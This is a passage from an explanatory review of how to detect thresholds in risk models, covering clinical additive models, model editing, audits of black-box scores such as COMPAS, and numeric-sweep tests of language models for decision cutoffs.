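| Systolic pressure | Pneumonia | Jump up as pressure falls below 80 mmHg | None shown |
| Age | MIMIC | Jumps up at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | None shown |
| Sodium | MIMIC | Reversal at 150 mEq/L | More water and electrolyte replacement |
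| Creatinine | Pneumonia, MIMIC | Reversal, with a peak around 3.5 mg/dL | More renal replacement therapy from 3 and again from 6 |
| Systolic pressure (Agarwal and colleagues) | MIMIC-II | Small drops after 175, 200 and 225 mmHg | None shown |

Blood urea nitrogen measures a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. In the pneumonia data, the bend at 40 was stronger for men, while women's risk rose continuously from 30 to 50. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors followed a threshold more closely for men. In MIMIC-II, risk rose sharply from 20 to 35, then leveled off until 100. The rise was much smaller in the later releases. They think this is likely due to better treatment protocols and to scores that combine urea with other measurements.

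This evidence is weak. A plateau is a kink, which could be caused by a well-placed treatment cutoff or by a danger that stops increasing. The bends' being at round numbers adds little support, because if every multiple of 5 counts as round, every point on the scale is within 2.5 units of a round number.

Lengerich and colleagues think the jump in risk at a systolic pressure (the higher blood pressure number) of 80 suggests adherence to a protocol. But doctors would treat low pressure below the cutoff, and an effective treatment would lower the risk there, whereas the risk goes up. It is also unclear whether the pressure is systolic, because Caruana and colleagues' list of the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data includes diastolic pressure, the lower number, but not systolic. A diastolic pressure of 80 is normal, and the data set codes many normal results as zero. This coding had already created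 a false threshold in the heart rate curve, so it might also have caused the jump at 80.

Upward jumps in predicted mortality risk with age fit a treatment rule if doctors treat older patients less aggressively. The jumps at 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out by the later MIMIC releases, but the one at 80 remained in all three. The jump at 80 also has some outside support, since Olenski and colleagues found that bypass surgery became less common right after patients' 80th birthdays. They studied a different treatment and different patients, but they observed doctors' decisions directly.

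In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found jumps at 67 and 86, which are not round numbers. For the jump at 67, they suggested that retirement at around 65 might change people's activity, insurance and willingness to seek care early, although this would not explain the two-year delay. For the jump at 86, they thought doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump might be an artifact, since the error bars were wider there. They recommended checking whether it persisted in another sample.

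In Agarwal and colleagues' model, risk rises as systolic pressure approaches 175, 200 and 225, and falls slightly after each. These drops are in the direction that effective treatment would produce. The researchers attribute them to treatments that doctors "probably" start at those levels, but they did not check this against treatment records. Tree models had produced abrupt changes at 175 and 225 even when the true curve was smooth. Agarwal and colleagues used neural networks, so the use of trees can't fully explain the drops. However, their networks were designed to fit jumps, and a chance pattern in the MIMIC-II patients could affect both kinds of model.

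Agarwal and colleagues could not explain the same model's dips in risk near a bilirubin level of 35 and at a carbon dioxide level of 37. These dips serve as an informal placebo test. If dips also occur where no treatment cutoff is known, some of the dips at round numbers may also be unrelated to treatment.

The model also had a bump at age 90, and Agarwal and colleagues remark that jumps at round numbers are often due to social effects. But to protect patients' privacy, American hospitals usually merge all ages above 89 before sharing records, and this alone could cause a jump at 90. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, attributes jumps at round numbers "almost always" to human, social or policy effects. This may be right if record-keeping counts as a human effect, but then a jump need not reflect a treatment decision.

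### Sodium and creatinine

Lengerich and colleagues' best evidence is for sodium and creatinine, because they also plotted how often MIMIC-IV patients received relevant treatments at each blood value.

A sodium level of 135 to 145 mEq/L is healthy. The risk of death rises on both sides of that range, but starts to fall at 150. Doctors regard 150 as moderately high, and patients above it more often received water and electrolyte replacement, such as sterile water, dextrose solution and dilute saline. The reversal appears in all three MIMIC releases. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little.

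Creatinine is another waste product that the kidneys remove. APACHE II and SOFA, two scores that rate how ill an intensive care patient is, both have a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL. In MIMIC-IV, risk was highest between 3 and 5 and fell sharply at higher levels. This pattern was stronger than in MIMIC-III. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow, round-the-clock form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues infer that the therapy and closer monitoring saved patients with the highest creatinine, and that more patients with moderately high levels might benefit from them.

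In both cases the risk falls surprisingly far. Patients with sodium above 155 had a lower risk than those at 145, the edge of the healthy range. According to Lengerich and colleagues, patients with severely raised creatinine had a lower risk than those with healthy levels. Dialysis can replace some of the work of failing kidneys, but it would be strange if it made patients safer than people whose kidneys work. Perhaps very abnormal results led to better care in general, as asthma apparently did. The patients may also have differed in ways the model didn't capture.

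There is evidence of such differences for creatinine. *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,600 intensive care patients who received dialysis for sudden kidney failure. Among those with creatinine below 4 mg/dL before dialysis, 44.9 percent died within 30 days, compared with 21.9 percent of those at 4 or above. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results, the odds of death were still 77 percent higher in the low group. The same pattern appeared in 694 patients from MIMIC-III.

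Every patient got dialysis, so whether they received it can't explain this difference. One reason may be that muscles produce creatinine, so a frail patient with little muscle can have a low level despite failing kidneys. Excess fluid also dilutes creatinine, and 30 percent of the low group had fluid overload, compared with 14 percent of the high group. The low group also had more failure of other organs. *The effects of muscle mass and quality on mortality of patients* supports the muscle explanation. Among 2,200 patients on continuous renal replacement therapy, those with more muscle for their body mass index were less likely to die.

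These studies include only patients on dialysis, so they don't fully answer the question. A patient with fairly low creatinine who still needs dialysis probably has some other serious problem, so the contrast may be smaller among all intensive care patients. Chang, Wu and colleagues also excluded people who had been on dialysis for years, whose creatinine can be very high even when they are stable. Lengerich and colleagues describe no such exclusion, so such patients may account for some of the low risk at high creatinine.

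The treatment records are still good evidence of doctors' habits. If renal replacement therapy becomes much more common at a creatinine level of 3 and again at 6, doctors are probably responding to creatinine at those levels, or to something closely tied to it, whether or not the therapy is what lowers the death rate. An auditor who looked only at the mortality curve would have wrongly placed the cutoff at roughly 3.5, the threshold in the scores.

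A better test would measure the jumps in treatment and in deaths at 3 and 6 in the same patients, as in a fuzzy regression discontinuity. If deaths didn't fall where treatment jumped, that would count against the treatment explanation.

### Sparse data and a single hospital

Reversals at extreme values depend on few patients, so some could be due to chance. The sodium reversal appears in three data sets, which is reassuring, but these are successive releases from one hospital and share some patients, so they are not independent confirmations. The reversal could also reflect a habit that persisted for years at that hospital but doesn't exist elsewhere.

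*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an explainable boosting machine trained on 15,589 stays at University Hospital Münster in Germany to predict which patients would soon return to intensive care or die. The model predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood took between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds to clot in one test. The doctors who inspected the model traced this to the way the hospital had run the test for heart surgery patients before a change in 2019. Someone without their local knowledge could easily have mistaken the pattern for a treatment threshold.

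That model also had a peak in risk at age 60 with no obvious explanation. The team reported that they tended to come up with explanations without clear evidence as they went through the curves. This is a serious concern for all research of this kind, because a doctor can probably think of a treatment that starts near almost any round number.

Lengerich and colleagues have not tested what happens when a hospital moves a cutoff, and they say that establishing a causal link between thresholds and patient outcomes will require prospective studies. Related evidence comes from the STARRT-AKI trial, which found in 2020 that starting dialysis earlier did not reduce deaths among about 3,000 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury. The trial did not test a creatinine cutoff, but its result makes the case for extending dialysis to more patients look considerably weaker.

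Even a genuine threshold in a risk curve doesn't show where treatment should begin. In a correction to *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014) point out that the best value for starting a treatment depends on how patients do with it, and changes as treatments improve. This is a different quantity from the value that best divides patients into high and low risk.

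### Editing a curve

A developer who finds a harmful jump in an additive model can remove it by redrawing the shape function, without changing the other curves. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a free tool for this. The user can select part of a curve and move it, replace it with a straight line, set it to zero, or make it rise steadily with as little change as possible. The tool updates the model's accuracy, shows which kinds of patients the edit affects most, and logs all edits.

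In their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues used the tool with a doctor to edit the pneumonia model:

- **Age 86 to 87:** They replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line, because the sudden rise could cause patients just below it to miss care.
- **Age over 100:** The predicted risk fell to that of patients about 30 years younger. They raised it to match slightly younger patients.
- **Asthma:** They set the effect to zero. In the 2021 example, this raises the score from −0.2 to 0, and so raises the predicted odds of death by about 22 percent.

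The edit for patients over 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and caused two more errors, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. This small loss doesn't show that the edit was right, because the sample contains the same treatments as the training data. Accuracy on the sample measures how well a model predicts outcomes under existing care, not what would have happened to asthmatic patients without intensive care, which a hospital needs to know before sending them home. Setting the asthma term to zero is also a compromise, since the true untreated risk of asthmatic patients may well be above average.

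Whether to edit a model depends on its purpose. Caruana points out that the original pneumonia model is suitable for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually get. A hospital that uses predictions to choose treatments needs a different model.

An edit can also remove real information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people who live past 100 may have genes that help them survive pneumonia. The team faced a similar choice with a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's curve for breathing rate had a plateau at moderately high rates. The doctor objected to replacing it with a straight line because many children breathe quickly due to asthma or bronchiolitis and are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. The team chose an edit that made the curve rise but kept the plateau.

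Experts who understand a pattern may still disagree about whether to keep it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model in which the predicted chance of repayment rose as the debt-to-income ratio went from 0 to 3 percent. Five thought the pattern made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed it anyway, one of them because a model should not "punish people with no debt". A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

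Hegselmann and colleagues removed entire curves. A team of three inspected 85 curves in four hours and deleted 18, mostly because they could not interpret them. AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680. However, it had been 0.681 before the developers added five curves for pairs of inputs, and the team deleted all five, so the inspection probably did little for accuracy beyond undoing their addition. The unexplained peak at age 60 stayed in the model. The researchers expect that another team would have made different choices because there was no precise rule for deleting curves.

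Deleting an input before training is usually worse than editing its curve afterward. Agarwal and colleagues warn that correlated inputs are likely to absorb a deleted input's effect, which makes the effect harder to find and remove. In the pneumonia model, for example, some of the asthma effect could move to wheezing or chronic lung disease.

Editing a model to smooth a curve removes the trace of a cutoff, even if doctors still follow the cutoff. An auditor looking for human rules therefore needs the original model and the log of edits.

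## Auditing risk scores whose workings are hidden

Many institutions buy risk scores from companies that keep the formula secret, so an auditor can't inspect the model's shape functions. If the auditor can query the model, they can still submit any case, real or invented, and see its score. With only a file of past scores, they are limited to the cases it contains.

### Curves from queries

With query access, an auditor can take one applicant, change the credit score from 500 to 800 a point at a time, and record the model's output at each value. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, call the result an *individual conditional expectation* curve. An older method, *partial dependence*, averages these curves over everyone in a data set:

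PD(z) = (1/n) · [F(z, c₁) + … + F(z, cₙ)]

Here F is the hidden model, z is the value given to everyone, and cᵢ is person i's other inputs. With 1,000 applicants and 301 credit scores, the calculation takes 301,000 queries.

Averaging is misleading when people face different cutoffs. Suppose the minimum credit score depends on the type of loan, and a hidden model predicts a 60 percent chance of denial for applicants below their minimum and 20 percent for those at or above it.

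| Credit score | Minimum 600 (%) | Minimum 620 (%) | Minimum 640 (%) | Minimum 660 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 590 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 610 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 630 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 650 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 670 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each applicant's curve drops by 40 points at a single score, but the average falls by 10 points from each row to the next. With dozens of different cutoffs, the average would form a ramp like the one in the clinic's pooled admissions. Here, though, the auditor doesn't need to know the cutoffs in advance to separate them. They can find where each person's curve drops, then check what people with the same cutoff have in common.

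A jump can also not show up in the average at all. Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which crossing zero on one input raised the outcome for some cases and lowered it for others, by up to 10 units, and fitted boosted trees to them. The partial dependence curve for that input was flat, but the individual curves rose or fell abruptly, almost entirely within 0.025 of zero. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends plotting individual curves alongside the average for this reason.

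Both methods can create cases that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on data in which two inputs were never both positive, and it still predicted rising values in that empty region. They suggest marking each person's actual value on that person's curve. A jump far from all the marks probably reflects how the model extrapolates rather than a rule in the training data.

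In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether auditors can find planted steps this way. They trained eight models on the records of stroke patients, then made a copy of each and added a step of 1.0 in log-odds to the copy's output at a random value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. A script that looked for large steps in partial dependence found all eight. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which could choose its own queries, found the step in all 24 runs.

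This test was fairly easy because the steps were large and identical for every patient, so averaging could not hide them. It was harder to tell which steps mattered. Across all its audits, including those of models without a planted step, GPT-6 Astra reported 921 steps, but 543 failed a check that required a jump of at least 0.25 in partial dependence. Most of those 543 were real but smaller steps in tree-based models, with a median size of 0.15.

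### Whether an imitation keeps the jump

An auditor without query access can train a readable model, often an additive one, to predict the hidden model's scores instead of real outcomes. This is called *distillation*, and the readable model is called a *mimic model*. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the mimic model's predictions and the hidden model's scores. The auditor then examines the mimic model's shape functions, which can reveal a cutoff in the hidden model only if the mimic model reproduces the jump there.

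Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, tested this on neural networks. In records of bicycle rentals, they added 1 to the outcome whenever humidity was between 55 and 65. They then trained a network on the altered records and a mimic model on the network's output. The mimic model's humidity curve had a bump in that range. In another experiment, a network received pneumonia patients' breathing rates and blood oxygen levels only as ranges, so its output could change only at the edges of those ranges. A mimic model given only the exact values recovered the expected ranges.

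These results are encouraging, but Tan and colleagues judged them from plots and did not measure how much of each jump remained. The hidden model may also have blurred a jump before anyone imitates it. In their tests on invented functions, the networks sometimes failed to fully capture sharp changes.

A mimic model can match the scores closely overall and still lose the jump. For comparison with GPT-6 Astra, Liu and Yang imitated their models with smooth splines, which cannot jump. The splines still reproduced at least 90 percent of the variance in every model's output, including the eight with a planted step. If the log-odds have a variance of 2 and the mimic turns a jump of 1.0 into a slope across a band that contains a tenth of the cases, the average squared error rises by only about 0.008, or 0.4 percent of the variance. Eshbaugh (2025) also warns, in *Faithful to What?*, that some close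 imitations of neural networks predict real outcomes worse than a plain linear model.

The position of a jump can also depend on the sample. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) shows how to generate enough artificial cases that a tree trained to imitate a model would very probably choose the same splits if it were trained again. This requires query access because the hidden model has to score the new cases, so an auditor with only a fixed file can't get more data this way.

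### Distill-and-Compare

A jump in a mimic model could come from the scoring formula, or it could reflect a real change in people's risk. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, separate the two with a second model. Their method needs a file that lists each person's score, some or all of the inputs, and what eventually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. It has four steps:

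1. Check whether the scores rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome. If not, transform them so that they do. The Chicago police score, for example, was nearly unrelated to outcomes below 350 and then rose sharply with them.
2. Train an additive model on the scores. This is the mimic model.
3. Train another additive model on the outcomes, using the same people and the same inputs. This is the *outcome model*.
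4. For each input, subtract the outcome model's curve from the mimic model's curve. A positive difference means that the score assigns more risk than the outcomes support.

In this invented example, a score treats people under 25 as especially risky. The curves are in log-odds.

| Age | Mimic curve | Outcome curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
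| 25 | 0.10 | 0.48 | −0.38 |
| 26 | 0.08 | 0.44 | −0.36 |

The mimic curve drops by 0.80 at age 25, while the outcome curve falls by 0.04, as it does every year. If people really became much safer at 25, or if the records of 24-year-olds were unusual in a way that affected their risk, the outcome curve should drop sharply too. The jump therefore probably comes from the scoring model. A developer may have coded the cutoff, or the model may have inherited a human rule through training on past decisions. The model is unlikely to have learned the cutoff from these same outcomes.

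This reasoning also depends on how precisely the auditor knows the outcome curve. Outcomes are usually yes or no and much noisier than scores, so the outcome model could miss a real jump.

Tan and colleagues calculate an interval for the difference by refitting both models many times. They draw several large samples of the cases, split each sample repeatedly into training and validation sets, and average the curves within each sample. The spread of these averages gives the variances and the covariance:

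interval = (s − o) ± 1.96 × √(Var(s) + Var(o) − 2 Cov(s, o))

Here s and o are the heights of the mimic and outcome curves at one value of the input. The covariance matters because both models are trained on the same people, so some of their errors cancel.

These intervals may be too narrow, although Tan and colleagues describe them as conservative. In their example split, each sample leaves out only 15 percent of the cases, so the intervals have the same possible flaw as those from InterpretML's refits. They also apply to only one age at a time. To test for a jump at 25, an auditor would need an interval for how much the difference changes from age 24 to 25, which the same refits could provide.

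### Four audits

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose makeup they knew. One published score estimates the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It adds 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered these weights from 126,457 stops described by 40 inputs, and gave every other input a weight of zero. An ordinary linear model did equally well, since the score is a simple sum of points for yes-or-no inputs. The test shows that the method can recover weights, but not that it can find cutoffs, because the score has none.

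The Chicago police score estimates a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender. The public file contains 16 inputs, and the police say the score uses eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the eight unused inputs, which include race and sex, but not for the eight used ones. The unused inputs were informative in the outcome model, so a lack of useful information in them doesn't explain the flat curves.

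The audit of Lending Club, an online lender, used loans from 2007 to 2011. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than later. The lender's score showed the same pattern, but much more weakly. Tan and colleagues think this could mean that the company updated its model slowly.

The fourth audit covered COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica had obtained scores and outcomes for fewer than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effects of earlier offenses and of age between 20 and 70. At ages 18 and 19, the mimic model predicted low risk, whereas in the outcome model risk appeared to be highest for the young. The models also differed above age 70, where their intervals did not overlap. Compared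 with the outcomes, the score assigned too much risk to African Americans and women, and too little to white people and men.

A lenient rule for teenagers would produce a low score that ends at 20. But only 3 percent of the people (at most about 210) were between 18 and 20, and 0.5 percent (at most about 35) were over 70. Tan and colleagues list this scarcity as one of several possible explanations for the differences. COMPAS may also be too simple. In their own models, the effect of being very young depended strongly on sex, charge severity and length of stay. If COMPAS can't represent such combinations, it may give all very young people a low score as a compromise. Its developers may also have deliberately kept it simple at extreme ages, where outcomes are hard to predict. Or COMPAS may use inputs that the file lacks. Tan and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right without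 further tests.

### Testing for missing inputs

One test for missing inputs measures whether the errors of the mimic model, which predicts the score, are correlated with those of the outcome model, which predicts reoffending. Suppose unemployment raises the score but isn't recorded in the audit data. Unemployed people will then tend to have higher scores than the mimic model predicts. If they also reoffend more often, the outcome model will tend to underestimate their risk too, so the two models' errors will be correlated.

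The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and zero or very close to it for the other three scores. Even a random forest predicted COMPAS scores poorly from the file, with a typical error of about 2 points on the ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes barely reduced the error, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem.

The test can miss an input that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, and an arbitrary rule may use such an input. A positive correlation is not proof either, because both models may make larger errors for people at medium risk.

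*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argues that missing inputs make the age curve from Distill-and-Compare unreliable. According to COMPAS's documentation, its general score draws on 26 questionnaire items besides age, and Rudin and colleagues could obtain only four. The others concern work, education and drug use. If teenagers answer those questions differently from people in their twenties, the mimic model will attribute the effect of those answers to age.

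Rudin and colleagues instead looked at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that at most ages somebody has the least risky answer to everything else, so the lowest score shows the contribution of age alone. This contribution fell by 0.056 points a year up to a kink at about 33, by 0.033 up to a second kink at about 50, and by 0.021 after that, with no dip at 18 or 19.

However, the analysis used connected straight lines, which can't show a jump, and excluded a few people whose scores were well below the curve because their recorded ages seemed wrong. Excluding them could have hidden a narrow dip. The kinks are also partly a product of the method, since fitting connected lines to any gradual curve produces some.

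COMPAS's documentation gives a formula that is linear in age. The company replied that the formula was informal and that transformations of variables were beyond the documentation's scope. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin et al., 2020) interprets this reply as a sign that COMPAS may transform age. The evidence is fairly good for a curved relationship between age and the score, but weak for a special rule at 18 and 19.

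### When outcomes carry the rule

Subtracting the curves can also hide a real rule. If a company trained a secret score on deaths at the hospital that treats patients whose blood values are above 5, the mimic and outcome curves would both drop at 5, so their difference would be smooth. An auditor should therefore inspect both curves before subtracting, and treat a jump they share as unexplained, not as natural. Tan and colleagues similarly warn that COMPAS outcomes may reflect historical discrimination against African Americans.

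A score can change the outcomes used to check it. If judges jail people with high scores for longer, those people have less opportunity to reoffend. In the invented example, people under 25 would then reoffend less because of their high scores, and the outcome curve could jump up at 25, where the mimic curve drops. The difference between the curves would then exaggerate the score's error.

*Algorithms in Judges' Hands* studies whether COMPAS affected confinement in Broward County, using more than ten thousand court records from before and after it was introduced. Outcomes recorded before a score was introduced can't reflect its influence, but an auditor who uses them has to assume that policing and the population have not changed much since.

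## How to test a language model for a cutoff

An auditor of a language model can write the test cases, whereas the auditors of COMPAS had to use the cases the courts had recorded. For example, the auditor can describe a loan applicant in a prompt, ask whether the lender should approve the loan, then change the credit score from 619 to 620 and ask again. A *numeric sweep* asks the same question many times, changing only one number. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. It draws each token at random, using probabilities that depend on the text so far.

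The sweep is an experiment because the auditor alone sets the running variable and every other stated fact is identical on both sides of the cutoff. It therefore doesn't need the density and balance tests that analysts run on historical data such as mortgage records, where applicants on either side of a debt limit may differ in other ways.

The model may still respond to facts that the prompt leaves out, since a credit score of 640 suggests fewer missed payments than a score of 600. These associations should change gradually, so they affect the curve's slope more than they create jumps. A more serious problem is that changing a number also changes its digits. Going from 599 to 600 changes all three, and the model may be responding to them instead of to the creditworthiness the score indicates.

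### The sweep and its estimator

Suppose an auditor suspects a minimum credit score of 620. The test has five steps:

1. Write a base case that the model sometimes approves and sometimes denies at scores near 620. If it approves 99 percent of the time on both sides, a jump has no room to appear.
2. Choose a fine grid of values, such as every score from 600 to 639.
3. Submit each version many times, in random order and in a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
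4. Fit one straight line to the answers below 620 and another to those at or above it, and measure the gap between the lines at 620.
5. Do the same at placebo cutoffs and see how the gap at 620 ranks among them.

For step 4, let xᵢ be the score in request i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer was to approve and 0 if not. With a suspected cutoff c and a bandwidth h, the upper line has the height a and slope b that minimize:

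sum over c ≤ xᵢ < c + h of (yᵢ − a − b(xᵢ − c))²

Its height at the cutoff is a₊(c). The same calculation for scores from c − h up to c gives a₋(c), and the estimated jump is:

J(c) = a₊(c) − a₋(c)

The rank in step 5 gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of placebo jumps at least as large as J(c)) ÷ (1 + number of placebo cutoffs)

The comparison ignores the sign of the jumps. With 19 placebo cutoffs, p can't be lower than 0.05.

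The placebos should resemble the suspected cutoff of 620, so they should also be multiples of 10. On a scale from 300 to 850, a bandwidth of 20 leaves 49 multiples of 10 whose windows don't straddle 620. But if the model denies nearly everyone at 350 and approves nearly everyone at 800, placebos there will show almost no jump, and 620 will look special by comparison. The auditor can fix this by adjusting the applicant's income or debts at each placebo until the decision is uncertain.

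If the auditor has no suspected cutoff, a coarse sweep can show where to look. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach to study how models judge images. It estimates the point at which each model is equally likely to call a shape angular or round, and concentrates trials near that point. After a first sweep, the auditor should test the value with the largest estimated jump on fresh answers, because the largest of many estimates is usually too large.

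### How many answers to collect

A simple version of the test compares approval rates at two neighboring scores. To detect a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ with 80 percent power, at the 5 percent significance level, the number of answers needed on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 50 and 60 percent, the test needs 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385, answers on each side. With 100 answers a side, it would reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

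| Approval rates (%) | Answers per side, two neighboring scores | Answers per side, fitted lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 55 | 1,562 | about 6,200 |
| 50 and 60 | 385 | about 1,500 |
| 50 and 70 | 91 | about 360 |
| 50 and 80 | 36 | about 140 |

Fitted lines need about four times as many answers as averages do, because the height of a line at the end of its range is harder to estimate. An analyst of historical records has little choice but to fit lines, since few cases lie right at the cutoff. In a sweep, the auditor could instead ask thousands of times about just 619 and 620. But any oddity in the model's response to the string "620" would then look like a cutoff. Fitted lines are less sensitive to such an oddity because they also use the answers at 621, 622 and so on, so it makes sense to use both methods.

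The formula also treats all answers as independent. Repeating one prompt shows only how the model treats that applicant in that wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026), which had models select genes from experimental data, found that a prompt could produce very stable answers across repeated runs while a similarly worded prompt produced different ones. An auditor collecting 385 answers on each side should therefore spread them over many applicants and several wordings. Using the same applicants on both sides cancels out the differences between them.

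Repeated runs show how much an answer varies by chance. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had models score 572 CVs from 0 to 100 against job descriptions, seven times each. The standard deviation of scores for the same CV was 4.1 points for GPT-6 Luna and 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol, two OpenAI models. On average, a single run left out 30 percent of Luna's usual top five candidates and 18 percent of Sol's. Changing a candidate's name or stated ethnicity altered the shortlists about as much as running the model again, or less. If variation between runs were the only noise, detecting a one-point jump between neighboring values would take about 265 scores at each value from Luna and 32 from Sol.

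### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

Some models let the auditor read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, so one request replaces hundreds of samples. The log-odds can help distinguish a cutoff from a steep but smooth rise. If the probability of approval rises from 12 percent at 619 to 88 percent at 621, the curve looks like a step, but the log-odds may be climbing in a straight line.

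These probabilities don't always match the frequency of actual replies. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked small open models for a number between 1 and 30. Among the allowed numbers, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79. They caution that such figures are not the frequencies of unrestricted replies and can change with the words just before the answer. An auditor should therefore check some of the probabilities against sampled answers.

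When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of "yes" at the end depends on the reasoning it has just written, so the auditor has to sample the whole response repeatedly. Ul Haq and colleagues note that the reasoning models they tested accept only the default *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the output is.

### Location and steepness

Any curve that goes from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" crosses 50 percent somewhere, so the crossing alone is not evidence of a cutoff. A logistic curve separates the crossing point, τ, from the steepness, a:

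P(yes at x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(x − τ)))

Suppose two models both have τ = 620. The first has a = 0.05, so its approval rate rises from 38 percent at a score of 610 to 62 percent at 630. The second has a = 2, so its approval rate rises from 12 percent at 619 to 88 percent at 621. Only the second model behaves as though it had a minimum score.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fitted this curve to 44 open models. The researchers asked 1,880 questions about whether using a tool was wise, such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room. A formula scored each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brought the situation to normal, and "yes" was correct only if the score was above zero. The table shows median results for the 21 models whose crossing points the researchers could estimate well with reasoning turned off.

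| Evidence for acting | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers (%) | 14 | 17 | 13 | 40 | 43 | 52 | 46 |

The rate of "yes" answers rises mainly between −1 and 0, with little change on either side. But 18 of the 21 fitted crossing points were above zero, some above +2, because the typical model answered "yes" only about half the time even when the action would help. In 9 of the 21 fits, the rate never reached 50 percent, so the fitted curve crossed that level where the data did not. An auditor who used τ as the cutoff would have put it in the wrong place.

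A curve with adjustable upper and lower levels avoids this mistake:

P(yes at x) = L + (U − L) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(x − τ)))

L and U are the levels on the two sides of the rise, and τ is now its midpoint, even if the rate there is not 50 percent. The data from Dong and colleagues are too coarse to show whether the rise is abrupt. A plain step predicted held-out answers about as well as the logistic curve, but a step and a steep slope look alike when scores are whole numbers. The questions at zero were also all of one type, in which the tool slightly overshot its goal.

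The crossing point can also reflect a preference for the word "no". To measure this, Dong and colleagues reversed the question, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. If τ_d is the real threshold and b is the effect of preferring "no", then:

τ(original) = τ_d + b and τ(reversed) = τ_d − b

Half the sum of the two crossing points gives the threshold τ_d, and half the difference gives b, the preference for answering "no". For Qwen3.5-27B, the original crossing point of +3.07 was the sum of a threshold of −0.17 and a preference of +3.24, so its apparent caution came almost entirely from the preference for "no". This was also true of three of the other 15 models tested, while the remaining 12 were still cautious after the correction. A credit audit can apply the same method by asking the model both whether the lender should approve the applicant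 and whether it should deny them. A real cutoff should produce a jump at the same score under both questions, in opposite directions.

Results may not carry over to another version of the same model. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. In four of the models tested, turning on reasoning lowered the crossing point by about one unit.

### Checking the test against known limits

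If a sweep finds no jump, either the model has no cutoff or the test can't detect it. A *positive control*, a case where the right answer changes at a known value, helps distinguish these possibilities. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses engineering problems as a positive control. Each problem sets a load or speed slightly above or below a calculated limit, either the load at which a steel beam collapses or the speed at which a spinning disk bursts. A model should reject a problem above the limit because no valid answer exists.

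Three of the 12 models tested, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, each rejected at least 69 of 70 impossible problems, some only 0.01 percent over the limit, and none of 70 possible ones. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 changed its decisions equally abruptly, but at a slightly different point. In one set of beams, it rejected none of the six that were 0.03 percent over the limit and all six that were 0.1 percent over. A language model's decisions can therefore change completely within a narrow range, and testing closely spaced values can locate the change.

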